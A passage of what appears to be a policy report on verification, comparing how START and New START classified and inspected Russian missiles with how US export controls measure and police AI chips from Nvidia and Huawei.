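In December 2007 the two sides agreed on how to handle the prototypes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007). Russia had converted one mobile test launcher from Topol-M to the RS-24 by replacing cables and boxes of launch equipment. Russia promised to mark the launcher with paint or something similar, give the United States a photograph of the marking, and open the launcher to inspection. The canisters leaving Votkinsk had a removable section painted red and a four-digit number on the side. The United States accepted these arrangements as sufficient.

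The agreement let each side identify and count the test equipment. It did not establish that the RS-24 was a new type, and the easy conversion shows how similar the two systems were. Podvig thought Washington was probably satisfied with the prototype explanation, partly because the Bush administration did not intend to extend START.

### Waiting for START to expire

*RS-24 Yars (SS-27 Mod 2)*, from the think tank CSIS, lists three flight tests by November 2008. That was well short of the 20 that would have required Russia to make the formal declaration and exhibit the missile, so only a deployment would have triggered those requirements. START expired on 5 December 2009, and after that Russia no longer had to do either.

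General Nikolai Solovtsov, then commander of the missile forces, said publicly in 2009 that the first RS-24s would go on duty "after the expiration of the START-1 treaty", Agence France-Presse reported. That October, his successor repeated that deployment would begin in December. American officials had said that the missile would violate the treaty, which Russia disputed, according to The Moscow Times' *A Warning as Clinton Arrives*.

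In July 2010 the State Department found that Russia had been in compliance with START "for the 15-year term of the Treaty", as the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading* (2010) emphasised. The Washington Times (2010) reported the same document as proof of continuing violations and quoted a passage about long-standing compliance issues. That passage began by acknowledging the "overall success" of START, so the two readings are closer than they look. A critic quoted in The New American accused Russia of cheating on START in spirit, "if not in the letter", by turning Topol-M into the RS-24. Americans had made the same charge about the SS-19 in the 1970s. The charge is weak in both cases because the other side had agreed only to the text.

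The end of START also made it harder to find out what Russia had deployed. Until then, up to 30 Americans at Votkinsk could inspect vehicles large enough to carry a missile and record missiles' serial numbers. They had to leave by 5 December. Two weeks earlier, in *NSWG Travel*, Senator Jon Kyl (2009) asked how the United States would monitor the RS-24 without them. An article he put into the Congressional Record suggested the loss might be modest. In it, a former inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect, and a retired officer said a state intent on cheating would build its missiles elsewhere.

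Outside analysts lost the treaty's published data and could not even establish when the RS-24 entered service. In January 2010 a Russian defence official reportedly predicted that it would go on duty from 2011 with three warheads (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, *No RS-24 until 2011*, 2010). Yuri Solomonov, whose institute had designed the missile, said that April that industry had delivered the first combat unit at the end of 2009. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces noted a regiment beginning combat duty only in March 2011.

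### What New START changed

New START settled the argument about Yars by listing it as a separate type. Article III named the ICBM types that each side had at signature, and the Russian list included the RS-12M (Topol), the RS-12M2 (Topol-M) and the RS-24 (Yars). Nobody had to prove by measurement that the three were different types.

The United States could accept this because New START counted actual warheads. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 and choose its own mix of weapons. If Russia put four warheads on a Yars, it used up four of its 1,550, whether or not the missile was new.

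The definition of a new type also changed. A different number of stages or kind of propellant still made a missile new, but the thresholds for changes in length and first-stage diameter fell to three per cent. Topol-M would have counted as new compared with Topol on both length and diameter. The lower thresholds did little harm, because an owner gained almost nothing by claiming a new type. Launch weight and throw-weight no longer counted, so the two sides could classify a missile without first agreeing on its weight. Inspectors could check the remaining dimensions with a tape measure.

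The owner still had to exhibit a new type so that the other side could confirm its characteristics and learn to recognise it. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each type's launch canister also had to be distinguishable from those of other types. A newly built missile came under the treaty when it first left the factory. If it used solid fuel, the owner had to give 48 hours' notice of its departure, so the other side knew when to look for it with satellites. This partly made up for the loss of the inspectors at Votkinsk.

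Because New START counted actual warheads, inspectors had more reason to look at the front of deployed missiles, which START had already allowed. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but each one had to have its own cover, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. If the host said an object was a decoy or ballast, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm it was not nuclear.

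### Avangard and Sarmat

Avangard is a boost-glide vehicle that can manoeuvre on the way to its target. It might have counted as a new kind of weapon under START. Russia could have argued that New START did not cover it, because the treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight.

Russia, however, put Avangard on the SS-19, a missile the treaty already covered. In November 2019 the Russian defence ministry announced that it had shown the system to American inspectors, and the first Avangards went on duty the following month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) lists 12 of these missiles with one glide vehicle each, so they would have counted as 12 missiles and 12 warheads.

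An exhibition could confirm which missile carried the Avangard glider and how many gliders it carried, which was enough for counting. It could not confirm how far or how sharply the glider could turn. The glider was built for that maneuverability, and New START did not limit it. The parties to a chip agreement could likewise count a processor correctly while learning little about what made it better than earlier ones.

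Sarmat is a very large liquid-fuelled missile that Russia designed to replace the SS-18. It was a simpler case under New START than it would have been under START, because New START dropped the ban on new heavy ICBMs. Russian officials accepted that the treaty would cover Sarmat as a new type of ICBM, with the usual data and exhibition. Russia first flew it in April 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty ten months later, before announcing any deployment.

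### Poseidon and Burevestnik

In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin announced two weapons outside the three categories that New START limited, which were ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range.

Like START, New START allowed either side to raise a possible new kind of weapon in the consultative commission, but it did not limit the weapon until both sides agreed on a limit. Russian officials said that Poseidon and Burevestnik lay outside the treaty and that including them would require an amendment. American officials wanted limits on Russia's new weapons but did not claim that the existing limits applied to them. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of these American officials told the Senate in May 2019 that Russia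 was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under New START. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, suggested that the two countries might expand the treaty to cover such weapons.

The disagreement then shifted to bargaining. Some American analysts wanted to extend New START first and negotiate about the new weapons afterwards, since most of those weapons would not enter service until the late 2020s. Others wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count them. In 2021 the Biden administration extended the treaty unchanged, which kept the inspections and data exchanges legally in force but gave up a source of pressure on Moscow.

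Russia seems to have had the better reading of the treaty's limits, and no exhibition could have changed that. Both sides knew roughly what a nuclear-powered torpedo was but disagreed about whether to limit it, and the rules favoured the side that preferred not to. An agreement on AI chips could avoid giving that side the advantage by assigning an unfamiliar processor a provisional count until the two sides agreed on a permanent one. The owner would then have a reason to negotiate, although the other side might exaggerate its doubts to slow the owner's programme.

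### What measurement could settle

The START commission dealt with many smaller disputes that a measurement could settle. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) records a question about how to measure the height of shelters for Russia's rail-based missiles. In 1995 Russia confirmed that the height should be measured to the highest point, and the two sides left the method to inspectors and their escorts on site. In 1996 the United States offered to let inspectors measure the distance between certain fittings on B-52 bombers, to show that they could not hold long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

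Reentry vehicles were harder to inspect, because the owner wanted to prove their number without revealing their design. Russian inspectors were not satisfied with what they could see of the Minuteman III, which counted as three warheads, so the Americans let them see more of the front section. Once, the escorts loosened the soft covers so that they draped over the reentry vehicles, which showed the vehicles' rough size and that the covers were not empty.

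The first stage of the Minuteman I, an old missile that the United States kept for research, had the same dimensions as those of the Minuteman II and III, so inspectors could not tell them apart by measuring. The United States put decals on the stages to distinguish them, but Russia maintained that a Minuteman I was really a Minuteman III. The Americans called this illogical and said it had no practical consequences, since START did not limit the number of either missile in storage. In 1996 they had only 26 Minuteman I first stages.

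Makers that sell identical-looking chips as different models would create many cases like this. A printed label would be enough if both models counted the same. If one counted for much more, inspectors would have to test what the chip could do and whether its owner could restore the parts the maker had disabled.

Measurement worked when the two sides had already agreed which figure would be decisive, as with Topol-M's first stage. With Yars, they would first have had to agree on the baseline. Under New START, the most important figure was the number of warheads on Russia's missiles, and by the treaty's last years the United States could no longer check it on site.

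### The end of inspections, data and the treaty

Both countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors from its sites. On 31 January 2023 the State Department found that this refusal broke the treaty. Three weeks later, on 21 February, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but it stopped sending data and notifications.

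As a result, the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not give Russia's totals or identify what Russia had dismantled. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* also describes estimating Russian forces as increasingly difficult. Its estimates draw on official statements, news reports and commercial satellite images, which are checked in private conversations with officials.

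Satellite images can help analysts count launchers, but any error in the number of warheads they assume per missile is multiplied across all the launchers. The 2025 estimate lists 206 Yars launchers and assumes four warheads on each missile. If each missile carried three, the total would fall by 206 warheads, or about 13 per cent of the treaty limit.

The SS-18 leaves more room for error. Podvig calculated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that if every SS-18 remained in service with its nominal ten warheads, Russia's ICBMs would carry about 1,370 warheads, leaving only 180 of the permitted 1,550 for all its submarines and bombers. Russia could therefore have met the limit only by retiring some SS-18s or loading them with fewer warheads, and American inspectors could no longer check whether it had.

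According to Schneider, the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once in the preceding years. This was an official judgement made without inspections. Schneider also suggests that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates, but here he is speculating about what Russia could have done while nobody was checking.

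New START expired on 5 February 2026, and by December no new agreement had replaced it. Schneider wrote in June that the United States still appeared to be observing the treaty's limits. A separate 1988 agreement, which Russia said in 2023 it would continue to observe, requires each side to announce the date, launch area and target area of a long-range missile test at least 24 hours ahead. The 1988 agreement does not require either side to give the missile's dimensions, show it to inspectors or say whether it is new.

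## Nvidia: chips designed around published thresholds

American export controls are the closest thing to a working rule that classifies AI chips by measurement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs them, publishes limits on a chip's speed and a few other characteristics. Shipping a chip above the limits to China requires a licence. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI accelerators, responded with slower chips for China that stayed just below the limits. BIS then changed the limits, and Nvidia designed new chips to fit them.

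### How the rules measure a chip

The basic step in an accelerator's arithmetic is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The industry counts this step as two operations, so the formula for Total Processing Performance is

TPP = 2 × *M* × *L*,

where *M* is the largest number of these steps that the chip could in theory perform each second, in trillions, and *L* is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. If the answer differs from one precision to another, the highest counts.

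The second measure, performance density, is

PD = TPP / *A*,

where *A* is the total area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Dies made with older, flat transistors don't count toward the area.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 312 × 8, or 4,992. Its die covers 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.04. The main limits in the current rules are 4,800 and 5.92, both slightly below the A100's figures, which suggests that BIS based them on this chip.

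Density matters because a customer can use several small chips in place of a big one. If a maker cut an accelerator with a TPP of 15,000 into five equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 3,000 but the same density as the original, so the density limit would cover it. But the limit doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so it would not cover ten pieces of 1,500 each.

A designer can also lower the density by disabling most of a large die, because the idle area still counts. START's drafters closed a similar loophole by excluding empty sections from a missile's first-stage length. A chip rule could likewise count only the working circuits, but inspectors would find those much harder to measure than a rocket stage.

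### From the A100 to the H20

In October 2022 BIS introduced a control on chips that met two conditions. Their links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, and their speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by bit length, had to be at least 4,800. Another category with a much lower threshold, listed in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), covered chips that performed at least 8 trillion operations a second.

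Nvidia's chips needed to fail only one condition, and the company chose link speed. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
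| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Slower links hamper training, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and arranged the work to reduce traffic between the chips.

BIS dropped the condition on links a year after introducing it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that BIS replaced the old paragraph with two simpler ones, which created two tiers for chips meant for data centres.

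| Tier | TPP and performance density |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density |
| Upper | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The A800 and H800 were now in the upper tier. Within weeks, details leaked of three new Nvidia chips for China, each a little below a different limit:

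| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20's TPP was 1.3 per cent below the limit. Nvidia had done nothing illegal, and neither had the Soviet Union when it used a gap in SALT I to build the SS-19. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that still enabled AI work, she would control it the very next day. The government took 16 months to control the H20.

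The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but almost 20 per cent more memory bandwidth, which the rules did not measure. It was therefore much better at running trained models than one would expect from its TPP. SALT II also left out missile accuracy, but accuracy was hard to observe from a distance, whereas Nvidia prints memory bandwidth on its data sheets.

BIS began to control the high-bandwidth memory that goes into accelerators in December 2024, with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration said that sales could resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted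 the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Each round improved the rule-makers' list of characteristics, but they always discovered its gaps from a product already on sale. The missile negotiators had the same trouble, though they worked more slowly. Correcting a treaty would take even longer, because both sides would have to agree to each change.

### Notified Advanced Computing

The lower tier had a requirement close to a START notification. BIS did not want to ban these chips outright, so it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A company could export a lower-tier chip without a full licence if it told BIS beforehand. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023) called these "gray-zone" chips.

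The exception also covered some faster chips, if the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300. A gaming chip below 4,800 needed neither a licence nor a notification, and Nvidia soon released a slower version of the card for China, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700.

The procedure is set out in BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. At least 25 calendar days before the first shipment, the exporter files electronically:

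- the chip's TPP
- its performance density
- a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it, and in particular whether it is for data centres.

The exporter must also have a written purchase order before shipping anything except commercial samples. One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the stated quantity and value, which can be estimates of future sales. In *License exceptions*, BIS recommends one model number per notification and does not let a distributor take part.

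If BIS registers a notification on 1 March, the exporter gets an answer by 26 March, the 25th day after registration. BIS may say earlier that a licence is needed. Otherwise its tracking system shows on the 25th day whether the exporter can use the exception and, if so, gives a confirmation number for the customs filing. The count of days pauses if Congress fails to fund the government, a disaster interrupts government services, or the filing system is down for several days.

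So an exporter who gets no reply from BIS can't ship. In *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, McClafferty and Mince (2024) warned clients that BIS did not intend to approve these transactions routinely. NAC is in effect a short licence application, whereas a START notification told the other side about a new missile without letting it refuse.

NAC also requires notification for each sale rather than each chip model. If Nvidia sells the same chip to five Chinese companies, it has to notify BIS five times, but it doesn't have to notify BIS of a new chip that it sells only to Americans. The exception also depends partly on how a chip is marketed, which the maker can change without changing the chip, so a treaty would do better to rely on what the chip can do.

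In April 2024 BIS added a second exception for certain countries it worried about less, which let exporters send them the same chips without a notification. According to BIS (2024), exports to China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo still required a notification, as did exports to companies headquartered there.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required exporters using the NAC exception to also report the chips' memory bandwidth, their own use of the exception over the past 12 months, and whether the chips were going into a data centre or computing cluster, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

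NAC probably still applies, since BIS's website still had filing instructions for it in August 2026. A November 2026 BIS rule removed several licence exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule, but NAC predates the AI Diffusion Rule. NAC matters less than its drafters expected because the H20 fell outside both tiers and never needed a notification.

### China asks about the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government said that H20 sales could resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. The regulator asked the company to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" (hidden functions that would let someone else locate the chip or shut it down) and to submit supporting documents.

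The regulator had some grounds for asking. Members of the US Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to report their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. The regulator also cited American experts who had said the technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely was mature. Neither point showed that the H20 had such functions. Nvidia denied that it did, and a few days later its chief security officer published a statement that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them.

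In the arms-control cases, a state wanted to know how capable the other side's weapon was. China wanted to know whether the H20 did anything Nvidia had not declared. Chinese companies owned H20s and could measure their speed, but a speed test would not reveal a hidden function, and no short test can prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has none. Nvidia could have offered design files and the software that runs inside the chip, which are among its most valuable secrets.

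The regulator does not appear to have published Nvidia's answers or any findings. That August, the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how sincere the security concern was. A treaty would have to account for this, because a state that can ask unlimited questions about a chip can use them to keep the chip out of its market.

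The case does show that a buyer's government can demand disclosure without a treaty if its market is large enough. That government still can't compel an honest answer, even though it can refuse the product.

### Independent testing of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, and is far faster than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set out the details. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports. It now reviews each application on its merits if the chip is below two limits.

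| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Here BIS fitted the limits to existing chips. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X, made by its American competitor AMD, as examples, and the TPP limit is less than 0.5 per cent above the MI325X's TPP.

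The rule also makes it pointless to design a chip for China alone. For any given chip, the total TPP an exporter sends to China may not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it can export up to 500,000 to China, but it cannot export a model it has never sold in the United States. This condition needs no technical threshold, and it might have prevented the A800, the H800 and the H20.

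The rule does require an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample, but the laboratory chooses the sample, not the exporter. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

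The exporter declares five figures in its application, and the rule names four of them for the laboratory to confirm:

| Figure | Exporter declares it | Laboratory must confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | Yes | Yes |
| Total memory bandwidth | Yes | Yes |
| Link bandwidth | Yes | Yes |
| Memory capacity in the package | Yes | Yes |
| Peak power at maximum TPP | Yes | Not named |

The exporter must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment. This is similar to START's duty to declare a variant, but it covers even small changes.

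This procedure is the part of American practice most useful for a treaty. It shows that a government will make a chip company submit its best-selling products to outside measurement, and that the company will accept this to reach a market. The procedure is in some ways stricter than a START exhibition, where the host chose the points of measurement.

Its definition of success could let a false declaration pass, though. The laboratory confirms that the four figures are "at or below" the declared ones, but TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs rarely reach. Suppose a maker declares a TPP of 20,000 for a chip whose true peak is 23,000. If the laboratory's test program reaches 80 per cent of the peak, the laboratory will measure 18,400 and the chip will pass. To catch the false figure, the laboratory would have to establish how many arithmetic units are active and how fast they can run,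 or know how much of the peak its program should reach. The rule sets no test method or sample size. START's throw-weight protocol contained pages of assumptions of this kind, down to the propellant left in the tanks.

BIS also described the tests more broadly than the rule does. In a press release, it said the tests would verify the chip's "performance and security". The rule's wording is "technical capabilities and functions", and every figure it lists concerns performance. Even a real security test would probably not satisfy China if only American laboratories could carry it out.

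So far the procedure has had little use. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was deciding case by case which imports to allow. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first approved deliveries were going to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for what was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

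The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, the laboratory certificates did not decide the outcome. The certificates show BIS what a chip can do, but officials still choose whether to approve its sale.

### Counting computing power by the data centre

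Until late 2026 a Chinese company could avoid these limits by renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese laboratory train models on them.

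The controls already depended on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they had needed licences since November 2023 to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the companies' offices were elsewhere. But that requirement does not cover a Malaysian company's data centre just because its customers are Chinese.

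BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed much of this gap. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. American companies that file reports do not need these licences.

Under the new rule on renting, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries access to chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Several sites count as one if their operator has networked them to work as a whole. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is 757 H200s. For B200s, it is 333.

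This is effectively attribution, with TPP in place of warheads. The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied the same method to whole countries, allowing most of them 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In August 2026, the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade rules, still required licence applicants to add up the TPP of all their chips and calculate it separately for any country with an allowance. The November rule formally rescinded the scheme.

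TPP is a convenient unit for a cap, but it would understate what some chips can do. One H200 uses as much of a TPP cap as 6.7 H20s, which together have more than five times the H200's memory bandwidth. A country that mainly wanted to run models would fill its allowance with chips like the H20, just as a state under START had reason to prefer missiles that could carry more warheads than the treaty counted.

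BIS has also had to consider makers who describe a chip falsely. It presumes that an advanced logic chip belongs in the upper tier unless the exporter can show otherwise, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists ways to do so, including through approved designers and approved packaging companies. When BIS introduced the presumption in 2025, an exporter could rebut it by having an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule narrowed the options. START mostly let the owner's figure stand during a dispute, the reverse of BIS's presumption. A presumption like BIS's gives the maker a reason to disclose, although in a treaty the other side could abuse it.

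### What Nvidia publishes

Nvidia already publishes much of the information a treaty would require, because it wants to sell its chips. It usually announces a new accelerator months before delivering it. It announced the H100 in March 2022 and began deliveries that autumn, and it announced the H200 in November 2023 for delivery from the second quarter of 2024.

A data sheet lists a chip's speed at each precision, memory capacity and bandwidth, link speed and maximum power. For the A100 and H100, Nvidia also published long technical papers that give the die area and the number of transistors. According to the H100 paper, the full die has 144 blocks of processors, and the main version of the product uses 132. Under START, the parties never got comparable detail about the inside of a missile.

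Early figures can change, however. In March 2025 Nvidia gave the memory bandwidth of its coming Rubin chip as 13 terabytes a second, but by January 2026 it had raised the figure to 22. A declaration based on the first announcement would have been wrong by far more than any of START's thresholds, so a treaty would need to require updates or set a later deadline.

The speeds also need interpretation. Nvidia's accelerators can skip some multiplications if two of every four numbers in a table are zero. This is called sparse arithmetic, and it doubles the theoretical speed, although many models can't use it. The H200's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with a note that this assumes sparsity. Multiplying that figure by 8 would give a TPP of 31,664, well above the limit of 21,000. But TPP counts only ordinary, or dense, arithmetic, so the chip's actual TPP is half that,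 15,832, which is under the limit.

Precision can matter as much. Nvidia built its Blackwell Ultra chip to be especially fast at 4 bits. In dense arithmetic it performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is therefore about 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. American rules use the higher number, which is simple but overstates the chip's performance for anyone who trains models at 8 bits.

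The number of chips in a machine depends on whether the maker counts packages or dies. Nvidia's Blackwell package contains two dies, and the company called a cabinet with 72 packages the NVL72. In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies instead, so the Rubin cabinet, also with 72 packages, became the NVL144. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to calling it the NVL72. Under a cap that relied on the maker's own count, the number of chips counted per cabinet would have doubled and then halved, although the number of packages never changed.

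Nvidia published least about the chips it designed to fit the export rules. Outsiders learned the H20's main figures from leaked product documents before any public launch. Density is also getting harder to check. When Nvidia announced Blackwell, it said that each of the two dies was as large as the manufacturing equipment allowed, but it did not give the area. Analysts can buy a chip and measure the die, but this takes time and they can do it only once the chip is on sale.

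### The limits of one government's rules

BIS can write and change these rules alone, which let it respond to the H20 with a letter and then reverse the decision in three months. A treaty partner would not accept figures that the other side could revise at will. Nvidia's customers in China have had good reason to doubt that any permission will last.

Nvidia tells BIS what it exports, and for the H200 it must also report how many it has shipped in the United States, but BIS does not pass these filings to China. There is no counterpart to START's data memorandum, and no commission where China could challenge a figure.

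The rules cover chips bound for foreign users, so they do not limit how many accelerators an American company installs in the United States. A treaty that capped computing power would have to cover chips in the United States first, since most of Nvidia's best chips go there. The rules also do not require a Chinese company such as Huawei to disclose what it has designed for customers in China.

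## Huawei: what is announced and what outsiders have had to find out

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend accelerators, said little about its future chips for years. In September 2025 it announced its chip plans for the next three years, the first time it had shared long-term plans, according to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap* (2025). It has since updated those plans and kept to most of the dates so far. But Huawei does not publish who makes its chips or how many it gets, so outsiders have had to work this out by cutting chips open and tracing supplies of memory.

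### The roadmap of September 2025

Eric Xu, one of the executives who take turns as Huawei's chairman, announced four chips in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The table adds memory figures from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and the TPP calculated from the announced speeds. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP | Memory | Links |
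|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 288 GB at 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same die with different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the 950DT for training and for writing the answer, which depend more on memory bandwidth. Under START, one would probably have been classed as a variant of the other. A cap based on TPP would count them equally, although the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

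Huawei announced the 970 three years ahead, while START required only 48 hours' notice before the first prototype left the factory. Xu called the roadmap a topic of great interest to customers, who have to plan their data centres years in advance. But nothing obliged Huawei to be exact, and Xu said the 960 would have twice the memory bandwidth of the 950 chips when the listed figure is 2.4 times that of the 950DT.

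Huawei has also changed its announced plans. In slides from April 2026, Huawei (2026) scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027. Five months later it split the 960 into two chips. 杨 (2026) reported in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* that the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Xu had described the largest linked system built from these chips as holding up to 15,488 of them, but it now held 4,096.

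李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, reported that the 960DT kept the speeds announced in 2025. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR's 4-bit speed was double what people had expected. If people had expected the figure in the 2025 roadmap, the 960PR's TPP would be about 32,000, twice that of the 960DT. A treaty that relied on the 2025 announcement would then list both chips under one entry, even though they should count differently.

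### What has shipped, and how fast it is

The 950PR arrived on time. The AI research organisation Epoch AI found that it was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The 950DT seems to have met its date too. The first cluster built from it began running in southern China in November 2026, for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

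Huawei's progress on the large systems it planned to build from the 950DT is less clear. Xu had promised systems linking up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. The machine Huawei showed in July had 1,024, according to Tencent Technology (2026). In September Huawei said that 950-series systems were in large-scale commercial use.

A chip that ships on time may still be slower than announced. Huawei rated the July machine at a million trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that is roughly the announced speed of one chip multiplied by 1,024, so it is not evidence that the chips reach their announced speed. Huawei also claimed that its large systems would make much better use of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster, but it based this claim on a simulation. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that some of the September figures still needed a data sheet.

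Outsiders have a little more evidence on the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Its declared peak speed at 16 bits is almost 80 per cent of that of Nvidia's H100. Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly got about 60 per cent of the H100's performance from it when running trained models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so these results do not show that the declared peak was false.

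The name of a component can be misleading. Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in most accelerators. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the dies for the usual high-bandwidth design. Inspectors could avoid an argument over names by measuring the bandwidth.

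### The 910C: one new chip or two old ones?

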